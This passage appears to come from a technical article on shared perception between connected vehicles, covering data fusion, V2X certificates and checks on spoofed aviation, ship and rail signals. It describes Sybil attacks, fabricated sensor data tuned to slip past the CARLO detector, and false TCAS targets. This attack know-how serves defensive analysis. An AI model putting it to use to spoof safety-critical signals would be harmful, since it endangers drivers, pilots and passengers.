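With a review every 100 milliseconds, the oncoming car at 50 km/h would appear in every third message, and the parked lorry once a second. If 30 cars were all moving at 50 km/h, the rule would cut 300 object reports a second to 100. Skipping these reports loses little while the oncoming car keeps a steady speed, because the receiver can calculate its position. If the car brakes hard, its speed changes by more than 0.5 m/s within a tenth of a second, so the next message includes it. The rule therefore saves capacity mostly when the receiver's predictions are good.

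ETSI has a separate rule for pedestrians, cyclists and animals because they are harder to predict. If any one of them has not appeared in a message for half a second, the sender should include them all.

An object must also have a quality score above 3 on a scale of 0 to 15. The score is the average of three ratings, which measure how long the sender has tracked the object, the detector's confidence, and how consistently the object has been detected. With the default settings, an object detected for the first time with 30 percent confidence gets ratings of 0, 4 and 15. These average 6 after rounding down, so the object passes. A message can therefore include objects that the sender is unsure about, and the sender doesn't have to include their scores.

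In dense traffic, many cars report the same object, and the channel can fill until messages get lost. ETSI proposes that senders that can use several channels leave out the objects with the lowest "value of information" when capacity is short, and it suggests eight ways to calculate this value. The simplest gives a low value to an object that many other cars have just reported. This saves capacity but removes independent reports, which ETSI notes may help receivers identify corrupted data if there are enough of them. A method based on viewing angle looks better in this respect because it gives a low value only to objects that another car has reported from a similar direction, and two cars looking from the same side are more likely to make the same mistake.

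All these rules assume that a sender can tell whether it already knows an object. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Collective Perception* points out that the rules stop working well when this matching is poor. A car that keeps mistaking a familiar object for a new one will keep sending it, so the rules no longer reduce how much it sends.

### Declaring the area in view

Suppose the third car's message lists no vehicle in the lane between 20 and 60 metres away from it. That stretch may be empty, out of range, or hidden behind a van. The message may also omit objects the sender knows about, so the receiver can't assume that the stretch is empty just because nothing is listed there. If it did, it could drive into an occupied lane even though nobody had sent a false message.

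ETSI therefore requires a sender to describe its sensors' coverage at least once a second in normal operation. The receiver works out which parts of that coverage are hidden by drawing lines from the sensor's position past the outer corners of each reported object and treating everything behind the object as unseen. A van 2 metres wide, 20 metres from the sensor, hides a strip 6 metres wide at 60 metres from the sensor. Any space inside the declared area and outside these hidden parts is probably clear if the sender has reported nothing there.

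A sensor's actual coverage sometimes differs from the coverage calculated from geometry. A radar may detect a vehicle hidden behind another, or heavy rain may shorten a camera's range. The sender can then describe up to eight regions, each with its own confidence level, that override the general description. The confidence level in the general description is optional, and without it the receiver has no information about how often the sensor misses things, only about where it points.

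The inclusion rules can also mislead a receiver, because the current message may omit the van even though it is still blocking the view. If the receiver stops tracking the van, it also loses the van's shadow, and the lane behind the van appears clear. ETSI therefore warns receivers to keep tracking objects from earlier messages.

A declared view takes a few bytes and lets the receiver tell when the lack of a reported object is evidence that nothing is there. It also helps expose false reports, since one car may report an object in a place that another has declared clear.

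### Aligning time and position

Before the turning car can use a report, it has to work out where the object is now. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a delay of 0.2 seconds puts a car 6 metres from its true position. If the receiver knows the delay, it can correct most of this by moving the object forward:

x(now) = x(measured) + v·Δt.

If the reported speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is off by 0.1 metres after 0.2 seconds. If the car has been braking at 6 m/s² since the measurement, the prediction is off by another 0.12 metres. The braking error grows with the square of the delay, so it reaches 3 metres after one second.

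The correction requires knowing the full delay. ETSI counts from the moment of measurement, because a time stamp from the moment of transmission would leave out the sender's processing time. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Collective Perception* notes that matching and tracking at the receiver also make the data older. An undetected clock error is worse than a known delay, because the receiver doesn't correct for it. If the two cars' clocks differ by 0.2 seconds, the full 6-metre error remains.

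The receiver must also convert positions. The third car measures the oncoming car's position relative to itself, and the turning car has to place that measurement on its own map. An error in the third car's own position shifts every object equally, but an error in its heading rotates every object's position around that car, so the displacement grows with distance. A heading error of one degree shifts an object by about 1 metre at 60 metres and 2.6 metres at 150 metres, which can be enough to put a distant car in the wrong lane even if the sensor measured its distance perfectly.

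Roadside sensors largely avoid this problem because they don't move. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium (2019), an industry group, cites the sensors' well-known position and wider view from above a junction as sources of better accuracy. An installer can carefully measure the position and direction of a sensor on a pole once, whereas a car has to estimate its own many times a second.

### Matching reports to objects

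The receiver next has to decide which reports describe the same object. If it fails to match two reports of one car, it records a second car that doesn't exist, called a ghost. If it combines reports of two different cars, it may lose one of them or put it in the wrong place.

For example, two cars might be queued at 0 and 7 metres along a lane. The receiver's own sensors place them correctly. Another vehicle also reports both cars, but an error in its own position shifts them to 4 and 11 metres. A "greedy" matching method, which always joins the closest remaining pair, joins the receiver's car at 7 metres to the other vehicle's car at 4 metres, because they are only 3 metres apart. The leftover reports, at 0 and 11 metres, are too far apart to join. The receiver now has three cars instead of two, and the middle one combines reports of two different cars.

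A method that minimises the total distance picks the correct pairs, which are 4 metres apart each and total 8 metres, while the greedy pairs total 3 + 11 = 14 metres. The Hungarian algorithm finds the lowest total efficiently, and Redmill and Srinivasan use it to match detections to existing tracks. Mohammadisarab and colleagues use an extended greedy method, so another matching method might have produced fewer ghosts.

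To judge whether two distance reports describe the same vehicle, a car needs the uncertainty of each. Suppose the turning car estimates that a vehicle is 50 metres away with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and another car's report puts a vehicle at 53 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the estimates are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 metres. Two reports of the same vehicle would then be at least 3 metres apart about 18 percent of the time, so it is reasonable to treat these as one vehicle. If both standard deviations were 0.2 metres, the same gap would almost certainly mean two vehicles or a fault.

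### Fusing two estimates

The standard way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The turning car's estimate gets a weight of 1/2² = 0.25 and the other car's report gets 1/1² = 1:

x = (0.25 × 50 + 1 × 53) / 1.25 = 52.4 metres

σ = 1 / √1.25 = 0.89 metres.

The result lies closer to the more precise report and is more precise than either. But the method needs the uncertainty of the whole report, including uncertainty about the sender's own position. Suppose the 1 metre covers only the sender's sensor, and the sender's satellite position adds another 2 metres. The report's deviation is then 2.24 metres and its weight is 0.2. The correct result is 51.3 metres with a deviation of 1.49 metres, so the original calculation was off by a metre and gave far too small a deviation.

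A car's direction has to be handled separately because lidar detectors often confuse the front and back of a car. If one report has the car facing north and another has it facing south, their average has it facing across the road. Redmill and Srinivasan avoid this by taking the direction from the report with the highest confidence and averaging only positions and sizes.

### When the same report arrives twice

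The calculation also assumes that each report is new evidence. Now suppose a fourth car receives the 53-metre report, adds it to its own map of the surroundings and lists the vehicle in its next message. The turning car receives the same measurement again from a different sender and counts it as a third estimate:

x = (0.25 × 50 + 1 × 53 + 1 × 53) / 2.25 = 52.7 metres

σ = 1 / √2.25 = 0.67 metres.

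The claimed deviation has fallen from 0.89 to 0.67 metres, although nobody has measured anything new. The actual deviation has risen slightly, to 0.92 metres, because the repeated report now has too much weight. The report appears more precise as more cars relay it. With ten copies, the receiver would claim a deviation of 0.31 metres when the actual deviation was about 0.98 metres.

ETSI's format doesn't rule this out, because a sender may build its messages from a database that includes reports from other cars. The standard has a label for data aggregated from other stations, but linking an object to its source is optional, so the receiver may be unable to recognise a copy. Cars also change their identifiers to protect privacy, and after a change they must report all their objects as new. A receiver could then briefly count one car as two senders.

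Reports can share errors even when none of them was relayed. Reflected satellite signals may give two cars in the same narrow street similar position errors. Successive reports from one car also overlap, because its tracking software builds each estimate partly on the one before. In both cases the second report adds less information than it seems to, as with the fog at the junction.

### Covariance intersection

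One remedy is to record where every measurement came from and remove duplicates. This preserves all the useful information, but every sender has to cooperate, and it doesn't help with shared satellite errors. Covariance intersection is a more cautious method for cases where the receiver doesn't know how far the reports depend on each other. For a single distance, it combines two estimates like this:

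1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x = σ² · (ω·x₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω)·x₂/σ₂²)

The share ω lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses the value that gives the smallest σ. Ordinary inverse-variance fusion counts each estimate in full, but covariance intersection gives the two estimates shares that add up to 1, so a duplicate doesn't reduce σ.

In the example, σ is smallest when the other car's report gets all the weight. The result is then 53 metres with a deviation of 1 metre, however many copies of the report arrive. This discards the receiver's own estimate. If the two estimates really were independent, combining them would have reduced the deviation to 0.89 metres.

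Covariance intersection is more useful when each car measures a different direction well. Suppose the turning car's estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre along the road and 4 metres across it, and the other car's has 4 metres along and 1 metre across. Covariance intersection weights the two estimates equally and gets about 1.4 metres in both directions, much better than the 4 metres each car has in its worse direction. Inverse-variance fusion would get 0.97 metres, but only if the errors were independent. The uncertainty from covariance intersection is about 40 percent wider, so an automated car using it would leave larger gaps or wait longer.

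That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the origin of the reports is unknown. A receiver that combines its own fresh measurement with one first-hand report can usually justify the sharper method, although a satellite error common to both could still make the result wrong.

Neither method protects against a sender that understates its own error, whether through poor calibration or on purpose. If the other car claims a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, inverse-variance fusion gives its report 400 times the weight of the receiver's own estimate, and covariance intersection uses only the report. A receiver may therefore want to consider a sender's past reliability as well as its stated uncertainty.

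Detectors are often badly calibrated. Redmill and Srinivasan compared their detector's uncertainty estimates with its actual errors. Correction reduced the average relative mismatch from 47 to 34 percent for position along one horizontal axis and from 53 to 26 percent for vehicle length, but the estimates for direction remained badly wrong. They left the use of the corrected estimates in shared perception to future work.

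### Passing on the uncertainty

The receiver's driving software needs the uncertainty as well as the position. In the fusion example, the vehicle is probably at 52.4 metres, but the software should allow for it being as close as 50.7 metres, the near end of the 95 percent range. After double counting, the near end appears to be 51.4 metres, so the receiving car plans with 0.7 metres less margin than it should.

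The software also needs to know how likely it is that the object exists at all. Redmill and Srinivasan's tracker raises its confidence in a vehicle with each new detection, using the rule

new confidence = 1 − (1 − old confidence)(1 − detection confidence).

The rule combines two independent reports at 80 percent confidence into one at 96 percent. If the second report is a copy of the first, confidence should stay at 80 percent, but the rule still raises it to 96, cutting the apparent chance of a false alarm from one in five to one in twenty-five. Covariance intersection doesn't fix this because it combines positions, not confidence levels.

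Redmill and Srinivasan's method deletes an object instead of passing it on if its position and size are too uncertain. This raised their V2V4Real score only from 69.8 to 70.2. That gain seems too small to justify deleting a hidden child, since a car can slow down even if the child's position is known only to within a 5-metre stretch. It would be better to pass the object on with its wide uncertainty, at least when the evidence that it exists is strong.

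### What honest sharing gains and loses

In a 2026 study, Mohammadisarab and colleagues ran more than 1,000 simulations of a four-lane motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, half of them connected. Each vehicle's sensors had a range of 200 metres. A vehicle counted as detected if the receiving vehicle placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Using only its own sensors, the receiver detected about 71 percent of vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked its view of the rest. With error-free messages, it detected about 98 percent, even at 500 metres.

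With very noisy sensors, the figures within 50 metres fell to 50 percent without sharing and about 75 percent with it. At 60 metres, the noisy sensors had a standard deviation of 3 metres and the good ones 6 centimetres. Many real sensors probably fall between the two, so these results are better read as limits than forecasts.

Only 35 percent of messages arrived from 500 metres away, but detection at that distance fell by only about 8 percent, because an average of 3.4 connected cars detected each vehicle. This is a reason not to cut too many repeated reports.

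The main drawback was ghost vehicles. A driver who braked for all of them would endanger the traffic behind. With good sensors and satellite errors of 2 metres, the receiver found on average one vehicle too many in each 50-metre band of distance, which contains about six real vehicles, counting both ahead and behind. With noisy sensors, it found about four too many.

A companion study, *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025; posted to a public archive in July 2026), varied the share of connected vehicles. With good sensors and small satellite errors, connecting 30 percent of vehicles was enough to detect over 88 percent of vehicles up to 300 metres away, and connecting 50 percent was enough to detect over 97 percent. With noisy sensors, detection never got much above 80 percent, even with every vehicle connected. Satellite errors lowered the detection rate by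 only about 2 percent but greatly increased the number of ghosts. A test that counts only detected vehicles would therefore miss most of the effect of satellite errors.

Positions also became less accurate as more cars sent reports, even for correctly matched vehicles within 50 metres. Correct inverse-variance fusion of independent reports should make positions more accurate. One likely reason it didn't is that the stated uncertainties covered the senders' sensors but not their satellite positioning errors, as in the 51.3-metre calculation. Some ghosts appeared even under the best conditions. Mohammadisarab and colleagues traced them to their matching method, which never joins two reports from the same sender, so a leftover report close to a matched one can remain as an extra vehicle. Better software could presumably remove some of these ghosts, but noisy data would still produce others.

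Both studies assumed perfect time alignment and a straight motorway. V2V4Real uses real sensors, but only two cars. The table gives Redmill and Srinivasan's results under a stricter test, in which a detection must overlap the true box by at least 70 percent. All three rows use the same detector and filter.

| Average precision | All distances | 0–30 m | 30–50 m | 50–100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 32.7 | 52.2 | 23.9 | 4.7 |
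| Two cars, no delay | 39.7 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 34.3 |
| Two cars, other car's data one frame old | 33.9 | 43.1 | 29.3 | 16.3 |

Beyond 50 metres, one car alone located almost no vehicles precisely, and sharing greatly improved the results. Within 30 metres, sharing made the results worse, probably because the second car's less accurate view degraded estimates that were already good. Under the looser 50 percent test, sharing helped at every distance, so the second car helped find nearby vehicles but made the estimates of their positions less precise.

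A one-frame delay removed most of the overall gain under the strict test. The method merges the two cars' boxes before its tracker predicts motion, so correcting for the delay before merging might recover some of that gain. Inverse-variance weighting itself contributed little, scoring 69.8 under the looser test against 69.0 for weighting by the detector's confidence. The comparison with the benchmark's basic object-list method, which scored 55.0, overstates the benefit of the fusion, because Redmill and Srinivasan's detector already scored 48.2 without sharing, against 39.8 for the benchmark's. Sharing added about 22 points to their score and 15 to the benchmark's.

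A receiver could avoid most of the loss at close range by trusting its own position estimates for nearby objects it sees clearly, and using shared reports mainly for distant or hidden ones. Redmill and Srinivasan suggest something similar for objects that both cars can see. At the junction, the turning car would rely entirely on the third car's report for the hidden car's position, because it has no estimate of its own.

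## Verifying who sent a signal

The turning car can't confirm the third car's report with its own sensors, but it can check that the report came from a registered vehicle and that nobody altered it on the way. Road vehicles do this with digital signatures. Aircraft and ships mostly can't check this, because the signals they rely on carry no proof of origin.

### Signing and checking a message

The third car's radio unit holds a private key and a public key, two mathematically linked values known as a key pair. It keeps the private key in secure hardware and lets everyone see the public key. The car uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes even one digit of the reported speed, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

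Anyone can generate a key pair, so a certificate authority has to vouch for the public key by issuing a certificate that ties it to a validity period and a set of permitted uses. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American system, SCMS. Its designers developed it for a national V2X mandate that regulators proposed in 2017 and later withdrew. A new car first gets an enrolment certificate, then uses it to request the certificates that it attaches to everyday messages.

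When the third car's message arrives, the turning car should check that:

1. the message is recent, so that nobody can reuse an old one
2. the certificate is still valid and covers this kind of message
3. a chain of certificates connects the sender's to a root authority that the turning car already trusts
4. the signature matches the message and the sender's public key
5. the certificate is not on a list of revoked ones

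With 100 cars in range, each sending ten messages a second, the turning car has 1,000 signatures a second to check. The certificates also take up radio capacity. A conventional certificate includes a 64-byte signature by the authority, and Trabucco and Ferretti (2026), in *Pseudorandom pseudonym implicit certificates for network-efficient V2X communications*, explain how "implicit" certificates avoid it. The receiver calculates the sender's public key from the certificate P and the authority's own public key:

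sender's key = H(P)·P + authority's key.

P and the keys are points on an elliptic curve, and H is a function that turns P into a number. A forger can invent a P but won't have the private key that matches the resulting public key, so the forged signature fails. If all 1,000 messages carry a certificate, using this type saves about 0.5 Mbit/s, or 5 percent of a 10 Mbit/s channel. SCMS uses this type of certificate.

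In Europe's system, the European Commission publishes lists of trusted authorities, so a car from one country can verify a warning from a roadworks trailer in another.

### Pseudonyms

A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to follow with a few roadside receivers. In both systems, cars therefore sign routine messages with pseudonym certificates, which don't identify the car or its owner, and switch between them. Brecht and colleagues give the example of switching every five minutes.

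An earlier American trial gave each certificate its own five-minute slot. A car would need 105,120 certificates a year, and over 95 percent of them would expire unused, because most cars spend most of the day parked. SCMS instead gives a car at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week, so a three-year supply is about 3,100 instead of more than 300,000.

The car doesn't have to generate and upload thousands of keys to get them. It picks one private number *a* and sends the public value A = aG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. A registration authority then expands this into as many public keys as it needs:

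Bᵢ = A + f(i)·G.

The car and the registration authority share the function f, but only the car knows *a*, so only the car can compute the matching private keys, a + f(i). A separate organisation issues the certificates and adds a random value to each key, so the registration authority can't recognise the keys on the road. At least two organisations would have to collude to get useful information for tracking a car. Someone who records every message along a route can still track the car by joining up the positions.

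### One device posing as many cars

Because a car's 20 certificates are all valid at the same time, anyone who gains control of its credentials can pose as 20 cars at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Brecht and colleagues chose this arrangement anyway because the alternatives wasted too many certificates. The registration authority limits the damage by issuing each device at most one set of certificates for the same period.

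Twenty false witnesses would still easily outnumber the few connected cars that detected each vehicle in the motorway simulations, so a receiver that took a majority vote would accept the attacker's report. Fusion would fail as it does with relayed copies of a report, making the receiver very sure of the position of a car that may not exist.

A receiver should not assume that messages signed with different certificates come from different vehicles unless it has other evidence that they do. Requiring each car to use one certificate all week would remove most of this problem, but it would also make cars much easier to track.

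### Revoking credentials

If a car's keys leak, or the car keeps sending false data, other vehicles need to stop accepting its messages. SCMS puts a 9-byte "linkage value" in each certificate so that the authorities don't have to publish an enormous list of individual certificates. They can publish a small secret instead, and every receiver can use it to calculate the linkage values of that car's remaining certificates. Receivers can't calculate earlier values from the secret, so it doesn't expose the journeys the car made before it misbehaved.

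The list still has to reach every car. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) adds that linkage values shorten the list but make receivers take significantly longer to decide whether to accept a message.

Under the European standard, by contrast, the authorities refuse to issue new pseudonyms to the offending car and let its existing ones expire, which can take weeks. A car that drives for an hour a day and sends ten messages a second could get about 250,000 more messages accepted in one week. Shorter pseudonym lifetimes would reduce that number, but cars would have to contact the authorities more often, and a car that had been out of contact for a while might have its genuine warnings rejected.

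Other researchers have proposed that a secure chip in the car delete its own credentials on command, but an attacker who controls the rest of the car could try to block the command. Scopelliti and colleagues designed a version in which the chip gets its time from the infrastructure rather than from the car. They used a formal verification tool to prove that revocation takes effect within a fixed time even if the attacker drops or delays messages. The proof assumes that the attacker hasn't broken into the chip, and they tested performance on a simulated network rather than real cars.

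These schemes start only after someone notices the misbehaviour, and Brecht and colleagues left detection to other work. An attacker who broke into the system could also revoke large numbers of honest cars, and other cars would then ignore their warnings.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on the third car's message proves that someone with a certified private key signed exactly that content. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, stress that this authenticates the sender but doesn't show that the data is correct. The private key may no longer be in the car it was issued to. Even if it is, malicious software may be feeding false messages to the hardware that signs them. Even an uncompromised car will sign a wrong position if someone is spoofing its satellite navigation.

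The signature does make it hard for the key holder to deny having sent the message. That would help the insurer trying to recover money from the third car's owner. However, the certificate is a pseudonym, so the insurer would need the authorities' help to link it to a particular car.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the receiver does with the message. The risk assessment behind SCMS assumed that messages would only trigger warnings to drivers. It concluded that false messages posed no direct risk to life, and that the main danger was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. That conclusion doesn't apply to cars that slow down by themselves, such as Volkswagens with Travel Assist.

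### Signals without authentication

ADS-B messages contain no authentication, as *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) notes. The TCAS collision-avoidance system has the same weakness, according to *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), because it relies on the same family of transponder messages. Ships also broadcast their identity, position and course without signatures over AIS, the Automatic Identification System. Most civil satellite navigation signals and some railways' emergency-stop radios lack authentication too.

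Aircraft broadcast their positions in ADS-B messages, which are unsigned for good reasons. An aircraft from any country has to be visible to every other aircraft it meets, without prior arrangement. Signing each message separately would also make it more than five times as long, since an ADS-B message has 112 bits and a 64-byte signature has 512, and would add to the risk of saturating the frequency. One signature could cover several messages, but a receiver that missed one of them might be unable to check the rest.

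Authentication would also require keys for every aircraft, an authority that all countries accept, and new equipment on aircraft that may fly for another 30 years. The transition is probably the hardest part. As long as some legitimate aircraft send unsigned messages, receivers have to accept unsigned messages, including an attacker's. If receivers began rejecting them when 90 percent of aircraft had been upgraded, the other 10 percent would disappear from their displays. A sensible compromise would be to keep displaying aircraft that send unsigned messages but mark them as unverified. Collision-avoidance equipment would still need a rule for whether to order a climb in response to an unverified aircraft.

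The argument for openness is even stronger for emergency signals. Polish trains have an analogue "radio-stop" function that makes every train in range brake when it receives a particular signal. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone transmitted the signal without authorisation and stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin. More unauthorised stops followed elsewhere over the weekend. Police arrested two Polish men in Białystok, one of them a police officer, over the incidents there. Suspicions of Russian involvement circulated at the time but are not well established.

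The railway operator said passengers had not been in danger. A false stop signal delays trains, but a receiver that rejects a real one because its certificate has expired could allow a collision. Poland's planned replacement, a digital railway radio, restricts access to the network, but it must still let any driver in trouble stop nearby trains.

Authentication can sometimes be added to a signal without abandoning old receivers, as satellite navigation shows. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered an authentication service to everyone. A satellite sends a short code with its navigation data and reveals the key to that code only when it is too late for a forger to use it. Older receivers ignore the codes. The service authenticates the data in the signal but not its time of arrival, which receivers use to calculate their distance from the satellite. It also does not protect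 against jamming.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Interference is now common around several conflicts. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of it from aircraft between January and late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. But frequent interference in a region doesn't prove that it caused any particular incident there.

On 31 August 2025, an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, landed in Plovdiv, Bulgaria. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that someone had jammed its GPS and that the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. The tracking service Flightradar24 pointed out that the aircraft's transponder had transmitted good GPS quality values throughout the flight. Bulgaria's government at first supported the jamming account but said within days that it had found no evidence of jamming. The incident is therefore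 not a confirmed case of jamming, let alone spoofing.

Two tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Ships in the area had been reporting heavy interference for days, and tracking data had recently placed the *Front Eagle* on dry land in Iran. But the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said that preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. A false position on a tracking map shows that something disturbed the ship's navigation or its AIS broadcast, but not what the crew could see on radar or through the window when the ships collided.

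### The warning about collision-avoidance equipment

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory about two weaknesses in TCAS that researchers in Italy and Switzerland had reported. According to the advisory, the first could put nonexistent aircraft on a crew's display and possibly trigger an instruction to climb or descend. The second, which CISA scored as more severe, could stop TCAS from issuing instructions.

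Only the second weakness has a fix, which is to upgrade the aircraft's transponder or move to the newer ACAS X collision-avoidance system. CISA knew of no public case of anyone exploiting either weakness and considered exploitation unlikely outside a laboratory because it requires very specific conditions.

A false instruction matters more in TCAS than in most systems because pilots must obey it, under a rule adopted after the Überlingen collision. The rule is still right for real conflicts, but it also means that a controller who sees no other aircraft on radar can't overrule a false alert.

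### The false alerts near Washington

Six weeks after the advisory, on 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport received TCAS alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), based on an FAA briefing, reports ten instructions to manoeuvre and three abandoned landings. According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for use within certain limits, but found that the Secret Service had exceeded them and given no notice.

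The Secret Service denied testing such equipment on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Nearly a year later, the Reuters report *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) still gave the FAA's explanation. That explanation is the best-supported account of the source, although the FAA hasn't published its spectrum analysis.

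How the equipment produced the alerts is less certain. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) examines radio recordings and 110 messages that eight aircraft broadcast automatically while TCAS was instructing their crews to manoeuvre. The alerts continued for three hours. The supposed intruder almost always appeared at the same altitude and usually within a few hundred metres, but no crew saw it in good visibility, and controllers had no radar return from it. The researchers ruled out an equipment fault on board because the aircraft came from two manufacturers and were built up to 17 years apart.

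Longo and colleagues then tested whether the intruder could have been a real, stationary object. Each aircraft's messages gave a distance to the intruder, so they drew a circle of that radius around each aircraft. If the object had been stationary, the circles would all have crossed at one point, but they didn't. An object could have produced these distances by flying along with each airliner in turn, but somebody would probably have seen it. They conclude that a transmitter on the ground was imitating an aircraft that appeared closer than the transmitter itself. They reproduced the effect in a laboratory with real avionics test equipment.

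They describe the events as consistent with a deliberate cyberattack, which goes further than the evidence. They acknowledge that a counter-drone system might transmit false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area, so their findings are compatible with the FAA's. If both are right, a government agency protecting a site sent signals that were false in effect, but there is no evidence that it meant to disturb airliners. Aireon, which tracks aircraft from space, also examined the data and said it could not settle the question for certain.

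The alerts weaken CISA's claim that false aircraft are mainly a laboratory problem. The intruder appeared to TCAS as an aircraft with an older type of transponder. TCAS has to take these transponders into account because real aircraft still carry them.

### Checking where a signal came from

Receivers can examine an unsigned signal physically, because its sender can't choose how long the signal takes to arrive from a given place. Suppose an aircraft broadcasts a position 10 km from receiver A and 25 km from receiver B. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the signal should reach A 50 microseconds before B. If it arrives only 30 microseconds earlier, the discrepancy is 20 microseconds, and

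20 µs × 300 m/µs = 6,000 m.

The claimed position therefore leaves about 6 km of the difference in path length unexplained. The transmitter must be at least about 3 km from the claimed position, because moving it 3 km from A's side towards B's can change the difference by 6 km, lengthening one path and shortening the other. It could be much farther away.

Two receivers can only narrow the transmitter's position to a curve. A third receiver gives a second curve, and on flat ground the transmitter should be where the two curves cross. Finding the altitude as well generally takes a fourth receiver. Air traffic services already use this method, called multilateration, to locate aircraft.

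The receivers' clocks have to agree closely, because a clock error of 20 microseconds would look exactly like the false position in the example. Many ground stations take their time from satellite navigation, so jamming that makes aircraft lose their positions could also disturb the check on those positions. A good backup clock at each station would prevent this for a while.

At a road junction, the distances are much shorter. To distinguish two cars 3 metres apart, receivers would need to measure arrival times to about 10 nanoseconds, and reflections from buildings can easily cause larger errors. The signal's direction may be more useful to a car. If a message is supposedly from a car straight ahead but the signal arrives from a car park on the right, something is wrong. But direction finding has to be reasonably precise. TCAS antennas can be wrong by up to 27 degrees, which at 1 km is an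 error of about 500 metres.

Signal strength is the easiest property to measure but the weakest evidence. In open space, a transmitter 400 metres away delivers a hundredth of the power it would deliver from 40 metres. But a distant sender can compensate by transmitting with more power, and a lorry in the way weakens an honest sender's signal. Comparing the strength at several receivers is better, because extra power doesn't change the ratios between the readings.

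These checks are particularly useful against a device that poses as 20 cars. All 20 signatures may be valid, but if one antenna transmits all the messages, they will arrive from the same direction and fade at the same moments. A satellite-navigation receiver with several antennas can use a similar test to detect a single spoofing transmitter, because its signals all come from one direction instead of from across the sky.

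Investigators can also use data from the affected aircraft to find a transmitter. Longo and colleagues combined the directions and distances that aircraft broadcast during false TCAS alerts, a method that needs no new equipment. In simulations, the median error was 855 metres. With the Washington data, two encounters were enough to narrow the source's location to about 4.3 square kilometres within an hour of the first alert. The method assumes a single transmitter that stays in one place. If there are several transmitters or the transmitter moves, the method should produce a widely spread result rather than a precise but wrong location.

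A position check can fail even when the sender isn't lying. An aircraft whose GPS receiver is being spoofed will broadcast the wrong position from its true location, and the signal's arrival times will reveal the discrepancy just as they would for a forger on the ground. Deleting such an aircraft from the display would be dangerous, because it is real and its crew may not know where they are. The receiver should reject the claimed position and, if enough stations received the signal, use the position calculated from the arrival times.

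## Checking whether an authenticated report is true

Signatures and arrival times can show that the third car sent its report from the side street, but not whether the oncoming lane is empty, so the turning car has to check the report's content as well as its origin.

### Invented and hidden vehicles

A fabricated report can describe a vehicle that doesn't exist, causing the receiver to wait or brake unnecessarily. It can also hide a real vehicle, which the receiver may then hit.

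Hiding a real vehicle is usually harder to notice than inventing a false one. Any sensor with a clear view of an invented vehicle's reported location can show that it isn't there. A hidden vehicle leaves no entry on the list to check, and it may be missing for an innocent reason. The sender's camera may have missed it, or the rules for saving radio capacity may have left it out of that message.

How much a dishonest sender can hide also depends on what the cars share. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested this in simulated scenes with three to five connected vehicles. When the vehicles exchanged object lists, a dishonest sender could invent a vehicle in 98.7 percent of cases but hide one in only 0.3 percent, because leaving a vehicle off one list doesn't delete it from the others. When the vehicles pooled raw data or features,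 one dishonest sender could invent or hide a vehicle in 86 to 99 percent of cases. This is another reason to prefer object lists, but they don't help at the junction, because only the third car can see the lane.

### Physical plausibility

The least demanding check uses only the reports. If one message reports a car 40 metres from the junction and the next, a tenth of a second later, reports it at 35 metres, the car would have to be travelling at 180 km/h. The receiver can also reject a car that overlaps a building or brakes harder than tyres allow. A car that disappears from a stretch of road with no exit is also suspicious, although an honest sender may have left it out of a message to save capacity.

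These checks catch broken sensors and careless attackers, but an attacker who knows the rules can fabricate data that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues showed this with CARLO, an existing lidar check that looks for laser beams that seem to pass through a supposedly solid vehicle. CARLO caught 78 percent of their original fabrications, with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. After they adapted the attack to evade CARLO, it caught 64 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 15 percent. After a further change, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked more than 70 percent of the time.

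### The receiver's own sensors

A receiver can also compare the report with its own sensing, which takes more computing but no extra radio messages. In the earlier example of 1,000 turns, a warning from the third car was right 28 percent of the time. Suppose the turning car has a clear view of the reported spot and its own sensors detect nothing there. If they detect 95 percent of real cars and raise false alarms on 5 percent of empty lanes, independently of the third car's errors, the chance that the warning is right falls to

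(0.28 × 0.05) / (0.28 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.95) ≈ 2 percent.

If the lorry blocks the view, the sensors detect nothing whether or not a car is there, so the figure stays at 28 percent. The receiver therefore has to work out which places it can see before it treats an empty reading as evidence.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a receiver that used only its own map of free and occupied space detected 70 to 78 percent of false vehicles but only 24 to 29 percent of missing ones. These figures include unintentional detection errors as well as attacks. Many of the missing vehicles were beyond the map's 50-metre range.

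### Comparing what several cars can see

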